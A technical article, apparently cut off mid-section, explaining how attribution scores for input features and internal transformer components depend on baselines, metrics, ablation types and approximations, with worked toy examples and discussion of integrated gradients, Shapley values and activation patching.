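# How robust are attributions of model behaviour to a model's components?

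## What does it mean to attribute a model's behaviour to its components?

Attribution, in machine learning, means giving each part of a model a score for how much it contributes to something the model does. For example, an applicant whose loan was turned down by a bank's model may want to know how much her income counted, and a researcher may want to know which pieces of a language model's network produced the right name at the end of a sentence. The first question is about an input feature and the second is about internal machinery, and separate research communities formed to study them. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* that the techniques are much the same: researchers perturb a part, take a gradient with respect to it, or fit a linear model to the results of many perturbations.

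A component is any part of a model that receives a score. It can be an input feature such as a pixel or a word, a single neuron, one of the larger units described below, or a connection between two of these. It can also be a learned feature, a direction in the model's internal state that seems to represent something recognisable.

### The parts of a transformer

Most of the internal components studied in this literature are parts of transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each one into a vector, its embedding. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has several attention heads, which move information from one token's position to another's, and an MLP block (a small ordinary neural network), which processes each position separately.

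Each attention head and MLP block reads a running total, computes something from it and adds the result back. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this total the residual stream. It is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all previous layers. The heads within a layer work independently, and their outputs add up. A final matrix then converts the stream into logits, one unnormalised score for each possible next token.

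Part of a head's effect on the answer can be read directly from the sum, because the head's output is added to it. But later heads and MLP blocks also take that output as input, often processing it nonlinearly, and the resulting changes in their own outputs are part of the head's effect too. To measure this indirect part, researchers have to intervene on the head and observe how the model's output changes.

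### Removal, and its cheap approximation

The most direct interference is ablation: take the component away and see what changes. Nothing can be truly absent from a network, though, because the later arithmetic needs some number in that slot. The number that the experimenter puts there is the baseline, and the attribution is

output with the component − output with the component replaced by its baseline.

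Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, list the common replacements for an internal component's value when ablating it: zero, its average over many inputs, its value on a randomly drawn input, or its own value plus noise. They also state the often unstated condition that the ablated model should differ from the original only in that value. Occlusion applies the same approach to input features. In the version that *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) describes, the experimenter replaces a patch of an image with zeros and scores the patch by the difference in output.

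For example, a model that computes 3*a* + *b* outputs 7 when *a* = 2 and *b* = 1. Setting *a* to zero reduces the output to 1, so *a* gets an attribution of 6. Setting only *b* to zero reduces the output to 6, so *b* gets an attribution of 1. The calculation is the same whether *a* and *b* represent two input features or two attention heads writing to the residual stream.

In a large network this takes a lot of compute, since every component needs its own run on every input, and there may be billions of components. The gradient can be used to estimate each component's effect without a separate run. The gradient of the output with respect to a is the rate at which the output changes as a changes slightly, here 3. Multiplying it by the difference between a and its baseline, 2 − 0, gives an estimate of 6. For b, the estimate is 1 × 1 = 1. When the component is internal and its baseline comes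 from another input, researchers call this method attribution patching. *AtP* (2024) reports that two forward passes and one backward pass give an estimate for every component on a given pair of prompts.

Removal and gradient agree here only because 3a + b is linear. Suppose we measure the square of the output instead. The square is 49, and removing a reduces it to 1, so the true attribution of a is 48. The gradient with respect to a is 2 × 7 × 3 = 42, and multiplying it by a's value, 2, gives 84, which is far too high.

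*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) gives a formula for such an error. Let M be the measured output as a function of the component's value a, and let δ be the change that the replacement makes to that value. The exact effect is M(a + δ) − M(a), and the estimate is the gradient times δ. The exact effect minus the estimate is ½δᵀHδ plus a remainder, where H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes the curvature of M. In the squared toy model, H is 18 and δ is −2, so the missing term is ½ × 18 × 4 = 36. Adding it to the estimate of −84 gives −48, which is the exact effect (the sign is negative because this formula subtracts "before" from "after"). The remainder is zero because the third derivative of a square is zero.

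Real networks are quite nonlinear, so the first-order approximation leaves a remainder. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared the gradient scores of connections with their measured effects and found an R² of 0.27, meaning that a straight-line fit between the two explains about a quarter of the variation. The slope of that line suggested that the gradient overstated effects by roughly a factor of two. Zhang and Wang trace most of the error to the layers after the patched component. Across three model families, the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times the curvature at the component itself, and the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04), so inspecting the component alone gives little warning of a bad estimate. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) still lists the adequacy of the first-order approximation as an open problem, but offers a partial answer.

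### What the 6 and the 1 take for granted

The scores 6 and 1 depend on five assumptions as well as on the model, and changing any one of those assumptions can change the scores.

| Assumption | In the first calculation | A different choice | Score of a | Score of b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Both components go to 0 | a goes to 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Output metric | The output itself | Its square | 48 | 13 |
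| Sample of inputs | One input, a = 2 and b = 1 | The average with a second input, a = −2 and b = 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Weights | 3a + b | a + 3b, after retraining | 2 | 3 |
| Other components | b stays at 1 when a goes | b rises to 5 when a goes | 2 | 1 |

In the sampling row, the attribution of a is −6 on the second input, so its average over the two inputs is zero. A reader who saw only the average would conclude that a does nothing, although it has a large effect on both inputs, in opposite directions.

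In the last row, leaving the other components as they are means not intervening on them. In a transformer, later components still recompute their values from the altered residual stream. If one of them compensates for the loss, the ablated component looks less important than it was.

An attribution also depends on how many components we remove at a time. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) defines a family of explanations by three choices: how to remove features, which model behaviour to examine, and how to summarise the effects. The choice of summary matters when components interact. In the squared toy model, removing one component at a time gives 48 and 13, which add up to 61, more than the 49 there is to share out. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, averages each component's effect over every order in which the components could be added. This gives 42 and 7, which add up to 49.

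### The indirect object task

Interpretability researchers often study one small task. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", the name that appears only once. Their main output metric is the logit difference, here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Across 100,000 such sentences, the difference averaged 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time. Probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of the logits, so a difference of 3.56 makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one.

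Changing the second "John" to "Mary", so that the sentence ends "Mary gave a drink to", flips the right answer to "John" and leaves nearly everything else the same. The changed sentence is a counterfactual input. Replacing a component's value with the value it takes on the other sentence is called activation patching, and it is more informative than replacing the value with zero. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes the method as three runs. The model is run on the original sentence and its internal values are stored. It is then run on the changed sentence, and run on that sentence again with one component set to its stored value. The component's score is the fraction of the lost logit difference that this recovers. If the logit difference is 3.5 in the original run, −3.5 in the changed run and 0 in the restored run, the component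 scores (0 + 3.5) / 7 = 0.5.

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard's *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2026) patches in the opposite direction, from the changed sentence into the original. It also subtracts the unpatched run from the patched one, so a helpful component gets a negative score. The sign is only a convention, but the direction of patching can change the size of the effect. In the squared toy model, removing *a* from the full model lowers the output by 48, while adding *a* to a model with both components at zero raises it by only 36.

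The choice of metric also affects which heads are found on the real task. Wang and colleagues found two heads in GPT-2 small that push against the right answer. When Zhang and Nanda swapped names as above, they found only one of these heads using the probability of the right answer, but both using the logit difference.

Single scores are usually a step towards a circuit, a small set of components and connections said to produce the behaviour. Wang and colleagues' circuit has 26 attention heads. To test it, they replaced the outputs of all other heads with averages taken over sentences with three unrelated names. The circuit's logit difference came within 0.46 of the full model's, or 87% of its performance. This test measures faithfulness, which is how closely an attribution or a circuit matches what the model does. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few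 Exact Measurements*, caution that accurate effects for separate components do not imply a faithful circuit when an experimenter intervenes on many together. The 61 and the 49 in the toy model illustrate the same difficulty.

### Measuring how much scores move

Three measures do most of the work when researchers compare one set of attributions with another.

Spearman rank correlation measures how similarly two methods rank the components, from −1 (reversed order) to 1 (identical order). Without ties, it equals 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of components and d is the difference between a component's two ranks. If two methods rank four components 1, 2, 3, 4 and 1, 3, 2, 4, the correlation is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. It ignores the size of the scores, so two methods correlate at 1 even if one gives every component twice the score the other does.

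The Jaccard index compares two sets, such as two circuits, by dividing the size of their overlap by the size of their union. For example, the circuits {A, B, C} and {B, C, D} share two of four components, which gives 0.5. This is a harsh value, since each circuit shares two-thirds of its components with the other. The index also depends on the threshold the researcher sets for including components, since a tiny change in a borderline component's score can move it across that threshold.

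The coefficient of variation describes the spread of a single component's score across inputs or repetitions. It is the standard deviation divided by the absolute value of the mean, so scores of 4 and 8 give 2 / 6 = 0.33. It can become very large when the mean is close to zero, and it is undefined for scores of 6 and −6, whose mean is zero.

### Robustness, faithfulness and changed questions

Robustness is how little an attribution changes when a stated assumption changes. It is easy to achieve and has no value on its own, because a method can be robust while ignoring what the model does. For example, a method that gives every component of every model a score of 1 produces the same result for any baseline, dataset or set of weights. If a method ranked attention heads by layer number, its rankings would have a Spearman correlation of 1 across retrained copies of a model.

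Faithful scores can still vary widely. For example, the scores of 6 and −6 that a receives on two inputs are both exact. Méloux and colleagues object that the usual checks on a circuit, including faithfulness, test its internal validity but not whether the same procedure would find it again on slightly different data.

How we should interpret a change in an attribution score depends on whether we have also changed the question. Once we specify the model, the component, the baseline, the output metric, the way of combining removals and the population of inputs, there is one right score, and any variation is error. The gradient's estimate of 84 instead of 48 is an approximation error. If averages over two batches of fifty sentences from the same population differ, that is sampling error, even when the score for each sentence is exact.

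Changing the baseline for a from 0 to 1, on the other hand, lowers its score from 6 to 3, though neither number is wrong. Similarly, Méloux and colleagues made counterfactual inputs by adding noise to the token embeddings. Varying the amount of noise, they write, "implies changing the experimental question", because the components that transmit a small disturbance need not be the ones that transmit a large one. A different result after retraining counts against a claim about how networks of that kind do the task, but not against a claim about one particular network, because new weights make a new model.

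Li and Janson's work makes it harder to argue that every baseline defines its own legitimate question. They take the aim of ablation to be finding out how well the model could have done without the component's information. A poor replacement value removes that information, but it can also make the model treat the input as a different one, or give later layers a combination of values that never occurred in training. Li and Janson call this spoofing. The damage from spoofing is error for a researcher with their aim, even if the ablation was computed exactly, but it is part of the answer for someone who only wants to know what happens when the value is zero.

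## How much does the baseline change attributions to input features?

In the toy model 3*a* + *b*, moving *a*'s baseline from 0 to 1 halved *a*'s score and left *b*'s unchanged. That result depends on the model being linear. When features interact, changing one feature's baseline also changes the scores of the others. This is easy to see with integrated gradients, one of the most widely used ways to score input features.

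### Integrated gradients

Mukund Sundararajan, Ankur Taly and Qiqi Yan introduced the method in 2017. It deals with a weakness of plain gradients called saturation: once a network is sure of its answer, its output barely responds to small changes in the pixels, even if it depends heavily on them. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, plotted an image classifier's output on the way from a baseline image to a real one, and the curve rose early and then went flat. Integrated gradients therefore collects gradients along the whole route. For a model f, an input x and a baseline x′, the score of feature i is

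IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

As α goes from 0 to 1, the point x′ + α(x − x′) moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input. By the chain rule, the output changes along this line at the rate Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∂f/∂xᵢ. Integrating that rate gives the total change in output, and each feature's term in the sum integrates to its score. So the scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. Completeness holds for any baseline, so we can't use it to choose one.

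In the squared toy model, (3*a* + *b*)², with *a* = 2, *b* = 1 and both baselines at zero, 3*a* + *b* equals 7α along the line from the baseline to the input. The gradient with respect to *a* is 6 × 7α, which averages 21, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives a score of 42. The same steps give *b* a score of 7, and the two scores add up to 49. If only *a*'s baseline moves to 1, the scores become 30 and 10, which add up to 40 because the output at the new baseline is 9 rather than 0. The score of *b* rises from 7 to 10 even though *b* and its baseline have not changed.

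Because the score includes the factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ), a pixel with the same value in the input and the baseline scores zero, whatever the gradients are. With a black baseline, the black parts of a killer whale therefore score zero. Sturmfels and colleagues give a medical example in which a model has learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous, and a patient has a reading of zero. With an all-zero baseline, that reading gets a score of zero, even though it would kill the patient. The method by definition treats a feature at its baseline value as missing, but here the zero is a real measurement.

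### Blurring, noise and averages

Any constant colour has this blind spot, so Sturmfels and colleagues considered alternatives. One is the valid image whose pixels each differ as much as possible from the input's. No pixel matches its baseline, but the image carries a lot of information about the original, so it hardly represents absence. A blurred copy looks more like missing information, but it favours fine detail because a pixel that resembles its neighbours hardly changes under blurring and so gets little credit. Random noise avoids that bias, but some noise pixels will be close to the input's values by chance.

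Averaging over many baselines removes the accidental effects of choosing any single one. Expected gradients, a method from Gabriel Erion and colleagues, draws baselines from a distribution, often the training data, and averages the integrated gradients scores. In the squared toy model, averaging over the two baselines above gives 36 and 8.5. These add up to 44.5, which is the output minus the average baseline output. The method takes more computation, and the user still has to choose the distribution of baselines.

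Sturmfels and colleagues compared baselines but declined to name a best one. They replaced the highest-scoring pixels in 1,000 correctly classified images and measured how far the output for the correct class fell. Training-data and uniform-noise baselines did better than most. But the blurred baseline did about as well when the test removed pixels by blurring them, which suggests that a baseline does better when it represents missing pixels the same way the test does. When they instead removed a box around the centre of the highlighted area, every baseline did about equally well, and only slightly better than random scores.

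Judging attributions by how they look is no more reliable. In one of their examples, a network had learned to classify digits from a patch hidden in the corner of each image. An edge detector, which doesn't use the network at all, produced a more convincing picture of the digit than the attribution that correctly highlighted the corner.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that a straight path from a zero baseline can start well outside the region that the training data cover. The scores include the gradients from there, even though training has not constrained them.

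### Shapley values and correlated features

The Shapley value, which averages a feature's effect over every order in which the features can arrive, avoids paths and gradients. Let v(S) be the model's output when only the features in the set S are known. With n features in all, the Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. The fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

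The notation v(S) does not specify which values replace the unknown features. *InstaSHAP* (2025) lists three common options: a fixed reference value, values drawn from the data regardless of the known features (marginal removal), and values drawn from cases that match the known features (conditional removal).

The difference appears when features are correlated. Suppose a bank's model uses only income, outputting 1 for applicants with high incomes and 0 for the rest. Half of all applicants have high incomes. They all live in the north of the city, and the other applicants all live elsewhere. Consider a northern applicant with a high income.

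| Features known | Output, marginal removal | Output, conditional removal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Income | 1 | 1 |
| District | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Under marginal removal, income contributes 0.5 whether it is added first or second, and district contributes nothing, so income scores 0.5 and district scores 0. Under conditional removal, whichever feature is added first contributes 0.5 and the second contributes nothing. Averaged over the two orders, each scores 0.25, so district gets half the credit even though the model doesn't use it.

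*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) describes a long-running disagreement over whether this is a flaw. Some researchers call it paradoxical, while others want it because a feature can matter indirectly, through whatever it is correlated with. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) calls the conditional approach "fundamentally flawed" for correlated features, arguing that marginal averaging corresponds to intervening on a feature. That argument is persuasive if the aim is to learn what the model computes. But as *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) notes, the intervention changes only the number going into the program, not the thing in the world that the number describes. If the aim is instead to learn what an applicant's district reveals about the bank's decision, 0.25 is a fair answer.

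Both choices also have practical drawbacks. Conditional removal needs a model of how the features depend on one another, and errors in that model affect the scores. Marginal removal creates applicants who do not exist, such as a northerner with a low income. This does no harm in the toy example, but a neural network may respond to such an applicant in ways that were never tested in training. Marginal removal still depends on baselines, since it gives the same scores as averaging fixed-baseline Shapley values over baselines drawn from the data.

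### Moving the zero

In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) found a way to change the attribution scores without changing the model's behaviour. A neuron in a network's first layer computes w·x + c, where w holds its weights and c is a constant called the bias. They add a fixed vector m to every input and subtract w·m from the bias. The neuron now computes w·(x + m) + c − w·m, which equals w·x + c, so the gradients and every later value in the network stay the same.

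Suppose we record *a* in the linear toy model as its distance above 1. The input *a* = 2 becomes 1, and the model becomes 3*a* + *b* + 3, which still outputs 7. The score of *a* against a baseline of zero drops from 6 to 3.

The experiment used MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits. One network received pixels between 0 and 1. A second network received the same pixels minus 1, with its biases adjusted to compensate, and both were right 98.3% of the time. Plain gradients gave identical maps for the two networks, but integrated gradients with a zero baseline gave different ones. This method compares the digit with the baseline, which is a black image in the first encoding and a white image in the second.

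Setting the baseline to the darkest value in the dataset kept the attributions from changing when the same constant was added to every pixel, because the baseline moved by that constant too. This baseline failed when Kindermans and colleagues added a checkerboard pattern instead. A single darkest value can't match a shift that varies from pixel to pixel, so the checkerboard appeared in the attribution maps.

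They conclude that these methods are unreliable, but it may be fairer to blame the zero baseline. If the baseline is shifted in the same way as the data, integrated gradients gives exactly the same scores as before, even when the shift is a checkerboard pattern. The scores therefore stay the same for an analyst who chooses a particular image as the baseline and preprocesses it like the rest of the data. If the analyst instead accepts a software default of zero, routine rescaling can change the scores without any warning, because zero then represents a different image.

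### What the scores cannot predict

Even when everyone agrees on a fixed baseline, a rejected loan applicant who sees that her income has a positive score can't, in general, tell from that score whether earning a little more would help. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*.

Two models can give a feature the same attribution even though they respond differently to small changes in it. Suppose there is one feature, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 1. The first model is f(x) = x, and the second rises from 0 to 2 at x = 0.5, then falls to 1 at x = 1. Both outputs go from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input, so completeness requires a score of 1 for each model. Yet near x = 1, a small increase in x raises the first model's output and lowers the second's.

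The theorem covers any method with two properties. One is completeness. The other is linearity: if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, then each feature's score depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a popular family of methods based on Shapley values, have both. The theorem also needs two conditions:

- The feature can vary continuously around the input, and the baseline puts some weight outside the neighbourhood that the user is asking about.
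- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine either of the local behaviours in question with many different piecewise linear shapes farther away. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

Under these conditions, a user who sees only the scores cannot be sure of doing better than random guessing about how the model behaves near the input. This result is for the worst case over all models in the class, and a trained network is not an arbitrary member of that class. But Bilodeau and colleagues also report failures on average, both in theory for a distribution of polynomial models and in experiments on eight standard datasets.

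Despite the theorem, most methods get linear models right. The gradient gives the effect of infinitesimally small changes, which complete and linear methods may still get wrong because they depend on the model's behaviour far away at the baseline. For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model many times on altered inputs. The theorem also does not show that the scores are miscalculated. A score of 1 correctly measures how much of the rise from the baseline belongs to x, but it does not predict how the output will change if x changes. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a clinical-trial study that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival, which the scores do not support.

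### Tests of attributions need baselines too

If researchers can't choose a baseline from theory, they might be able to choose one with a benchmark. The usual benchmarks are deletion and insertion tests. In a deletion test, the experimenter replaces pixels with a baseline, starting with those that have the highest attribution scores, and adds up the model's outputs after each step. A lower total counts as better because it means the output fell sooner. An insertion test starts from a baseline image and restores the pixels in the same order, so a higher total counts as better.

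Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, argue that these tests have the same problem they are meant to solve, even for a linear model. Suppose the model is again 3*a* + *b*, now with *a* = 1 and *b* = 5, so the output is 8. Saliency, which scores a feature by its gradient, ranks *a* first (3 against 1). Gradient times input ranks *b* first (5 against 3), as do integrated gradients and occlusion with a zero baseline.

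If deletion sets features to zero, removing *b* first gives outputs of 3 and 0, a total of 3, while removing *a* first gives 5 and 0, a total of 5. Gradient times input ranks *b* first, so it gives the lower total. It gives the lowest total for every linear model, because each removal lowers the output by weight times value and the total is smallest when the largest drops come first.

Picard and colleagues then replace zeroing with added noise, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and state that saliency becomes the best method, but their algebra contains an error. The noise averages ½, so it raises the output by half the feature's weight. Disturbing *a* first gives average outputs of 9.5 and 10, and disturbing *b* first gives 8.5 and 10. Disturbing the feature with the smallest weight first therefore gives the lower total, so the best ranking is the reverse of saliency's. Their result holds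 for noise between −1 and 0, where disturbing *a* first gives 6.5 and 6 and disturbing *b* first gives 7.5 and 6. If anything, the correction strengthens their case, since changing only the sign of the noise turns the best ranking into the worst.

The baseline also matters in a real network. Picard and colleagues scored more than 15 attribution methods on ResNet50, a standard image classifier, and the methods' ranking by deletion score changed markedly with the baseline. Their ranking by insertion score was steadier, but this was because 80% of that score came from images unlike anything in the training data. The insertion test therefore mostly measured how quickly a method made the images resemble the training data again.

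They want a baseline that removes information without producing such strange images, but the usual baselines do better on one aim only by doing worse on the other. Filling the gap with a realistic reconstruction also fails, because it can put back the information that was removed. If a classifier recognises huskies by the snow behind them, the reconstruction replaces snow with more snow. They instead build a baseline for each network by searching for an image that brings all the values entering the last layer as close to zero as possible, so that only that layer's bias produces the output. To keep the image natural, they hold the strength of each spatial frequency at its average over the dataset and adjust only the phases, which determine where the patterns fall. On ResNet50 this gave a better trade-off than the standard baselines. However, each network has its own baseline, which makes deletion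 scores harder to compare between networks, and the search may not find the best image.

### Some benchmark scores barely move

Changing the baseline does not always change the results much. Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, tested their variant of integrated gradients with twelve baselines on two image classifiers. The choice of constant colour made little difference to insertion, deletion and two related scores, which stayed within 0.7% of the average for constant baselines on EVA-02 and within 4% on ResNet101. Gaussian noise had a less consistent effect, reducing the overlap between the highlighted pixels and the labelled object from 0.132 to 0.032 on EVA-02, but only from 0.162 to 0.158 on ResNet101.

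This is less reassuring than it looks. The variant divides each step's change in output using weights based on squared gradients, so its formula lacks the factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) that makes integrated gradients give zero attribution to pixels matching the baseline's colour. In addition, Myana and colleagues compared benchmark averages, which can agree even when the individual attribution maps differ.

In *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026), the choice of baseline affected plain integrated gradients much more than the new method that the paper proposes. On 500 images, integrated gradients scored 0.156 on the DiffID benchmark with a zero baseline, 0.272 with the average colour and 0.304 with a blurred copy of the image, where higher is better. The new method scored 0.345, 0.325 and 0.314. Its score was more than twice that of integrated gradients with the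 default zero baseline, but only 0.010 higher with the blurred copy.

### Can domain knowledge settle the matter?

People who know their subject may be able to choose a baseline that isn't arbitrary. A doctor could use healthy tissue, for example, and a physicist could use an uneventful collision. *FRInGe* (2026) cites work in particle physics in which averaging over background events gave more meaningful attributions than a baseline of zero.

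Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025) develop this reply furthest, in *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*. They say the baseline for a medical image should show the same patient without the disease. The classifier should detect no sign of the disease in it, and it should be a plausible image that stays close to the patient's own. They produced such counterfactual images with a variational autoencoder (VAE) and a diffusion model, then measured how much of the total attribution fell outside the region annotated as diseased in the datasets.

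| Baseline | Pressure recordings of the gullet | Chest X-rays | Brain MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| Ones | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Blurred copy | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| Uniform noise | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| Average over training samples | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| Counterfactual, VAE | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.61 |
| Counterfactual, diffusion | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.60 |

A different standard baseline is best in each of the three columns. The gullet recordings also show the blood-sugar problem in real data, because the disease can appear as missing pressure, and a baseline of zeros then matches the sign the doctor is looking for.

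Still, the measure favours counterfactuals to some extent. A healthy version of the image differs from the original mainly in the diseased region, and integrated gradients can only give credit where the two differ. This can't fully explain the result, because the plain difference between the images, used as a map, did far worse, with 0.87 to 0.97 of its weight outside the region. A bigger problem is that the classifier may not rely only on the region the annotators marked. Geiger and colleagues took the zero-baseline map and erased everything outside that region. If the region held all that mattered to the classifier, this map should have done well in deletion tests, but it did not do well on any of the three datasets. They could not tell whether the classifier was using other parts of the image or the alterations themselves were disrupting its predictions.

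Knowledge of the subject also doesn't guarantee that a baseline is neutral for the model. Picard and colleagues found that their network confidently assigned classes to most of the supposedly empty baseline images. Whether a model treats a baseline as neutral is easy to check. All 14 test networks in *WOMBAT* (2026), a benchmark for attributions on molecules, predict that no pattern is present when their input is all zeros, which gives that baseline a justification that most lack.

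Requiring the baseline to have a neutral output still doesn't determine the scores. In the squared toy model, the output is 0 both at *a* = 0, *b* = 0 and at *a* = 1, *b* = −3. Integrated gradients gives *a* 42 and *b* 7 from the first baseline, but 21 and 28 from the second. The total is 49 both times, but the more important feature changes from *a* to *b*. Subject knowledge may rule out one of the baselines, for example if *b* can't be negative, but it often leaves several candidates, like the two kinds of healthy image in the medical study.

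An expert can say which comparison is worth making. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) counts an explicit baseline as a possible advantage, since it makes clear what question is being asked, and warns against average states that the physical system never enters. A doctor could sensibly compare a scan with a healthy version of the same patient or with the average patient. The two comparisons will give different attribution scores, and neither set can replace the other. The same choice arises for attention heads and neurons, where it is much harder to say what value would correspond to a healthy scan.

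## How much does the baseline change the importance of internal components?

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that zero, the obvious baseline for an attention head or a neuron, is an arbitrary value inside a network, and we have no reason to expect it to have a neutral effect on later layers.

In the earlier example, 3*a* + *b* with *a* = 2 and *b* = 1, zero baselines gave *a* a score of 6 and *b* a score of 1. If we instead replace *a* with its average over the inputs of interest, say 1.9, the output only falls from 7 to 6.7, so *a*'s score drops to 0.3. If *b*'s baseline stays at zero, *b* still scores 1 and is now the more important component.

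*Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, splits a head's output into its average over many prompts and its deviation from that average on the current prompt. In the toy model, *a* has an average of 1.9 and a deviation of 0.1. Replacing *a* with zero removes both parts, while replacing it with its average removes only the deviation. A head that writes nearly the same vector on every input can therefore look important when the baseline is zero and useless when the baseline is the average.

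The constant part affects the output, so zero is a reasonable baseline for testing what happens when a head is switched off completely. *Thinking Sparks!* uses it for that purpose, as a deliberately severe test. But an engineer who deletes heads to make a model smaller can still keep the constant part. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (Asiaee, 2026) shows that if the next step is linear, the engineer can multiply the constant by the component's outgoing weights and add the result to the next bias.

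### Six replacements

| Ablation | What replaces the component's value | What it deletes | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | The average and all variation | Nothing |
| Mean | The average over many inputs | Variation between inputs | The average |
| Resample | The value on a randomly drawn input | The link to the current input | The usual range of values |
| Counterfactual | The value on a paired input with a different deciding detail | The deciding detail | Whatever the two inputs share |
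| Gaussian noise | The original value plus random noise | Fine distinctions, and more of them as the noise grows | A blurred version of the original |
| Optimal | The constant that does the least damage | Variation between inputs | The most helpful constant |

Li and Janson call an ablation total if the replacement value does not depend on the current input. Zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation are all total. Adding Gaussian noise is only partial, because the result still depends on the original value. Counterfactual ablation is also partial, because if two sentences about a shop differ only in the names, the replacement can still carry information about the shop.

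Small details can spoil an ablation that is meant to be total. Li and Janson average each component separately at every token position, but only the longest prompt in a dataset reaches the last position, so the average there would be that prompt's own value. To avoid this, they pool all positions beyond the length of the shortest prompt. They also leave the first position unchanged when they set a component to zero. That position holds a padding token that is the same in every prompt, and attention heads may read from it when no other token stands out.

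A network learns to treat zero as a neutral value when it is trained with dropout, which sets random parts of the network to zero. But retraining with dropout produces a different model, and Li and Janson expect it to spread the same computation over more components, which makes each one harder to interpret.

### When zero and the mean agree

Several studies have run both zero and mean ablation and found similar results. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), removing the five most important heads for school mathematics from Llama-3.1-8B lowered performance by 40.6% with zero ablation and 36.3% with mean ablation. The standard deviations were 6.8 and 5.9, so the difference may be noise.

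*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) suggests a reason for some of this agreement. The study ablated the 1% of units most involved in various rules of grammar, and correlated the loss of accuracy under zero ablation with the loss under mean ablation. For Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral models, the correlations were between 0.988 and 0.999. But the average activations in these models were about 0.0001 or smaller, so the two methods inserted almost the same number. The choice of method matters in GPT-2, the model used in much of the classic work on circuits, where the averages were often well away from zero and the correlation was 0.541. Agreement between zero and mean ablation is therefore weak evidence of robustness unless the average activation differs noticeably from zero.

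Agreement between baselines about the most important component can also be uninformative. *Beyond Importance* (2026) reports that, on a test of factual recall in GPT-2 small, zero ablation, mean ablation and swapping in values from a matched prompt all rank the first MLP block highest among 24 groups of components. But Zhang and Nanda point out that this block has a large effect on GPT-2's output whatever the task. Almost any method would therefore rank it near the top.

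### Deletion and spoofing

A classifier with only two possible inputs, *x* and *x*′, might rely on one component to tell them apart, giving the first label a probability of 1 for *x* and the second label a probability of 1 for *x*′. If the component's information were removed, we would expect the classifier to give each label a probability of 0.5. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the output has moved from the original, and is zero when the two probability distributions are the same. For this change it is log 2, or about 0.69. But if we process *x* and insert the component's value from *x*′, the classifier gives the wrong label a probability of 1, and the divergence is infinite.

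The component performed the same function in both cases. Li and Janson use the example to separate deletion, the loss of information about the input, from spoofing, the insertion of misleading information. Only the effect of deletion measures how much the model depended on the component's information.

In the indirect object task, for example, replacing a head's value with its value from a sentence about Alice might make the model answer "Alice", or the new value might conflict with other components that still carry the name "Mary".

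Researchers often describe this as an out-of-distribution problem, meaning that the ablation creates internal states unlike those the model normally has. Li and Janson find that description too imprecise. The values of a network's components depend so closely on one another that changing almost any one of them produces an abnormal combination, but some of these combinations are harmless because later layers respond to the new value as they did to the old one. A normal state can also give misleading results if it belongs to a different input, as in the two-input classifier.

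### Noise against token replacement

An earlier debate about Gaussian noise involved the same problem. In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues studied how GPT models recall facts. They added noise to the embeddings of a prompt's subject, such as "The Eiffel Tower", and then restored the original activations in individual parts of the network. They concluded that much of the recall happens in the middle MLP layers as they process the subject's last token.

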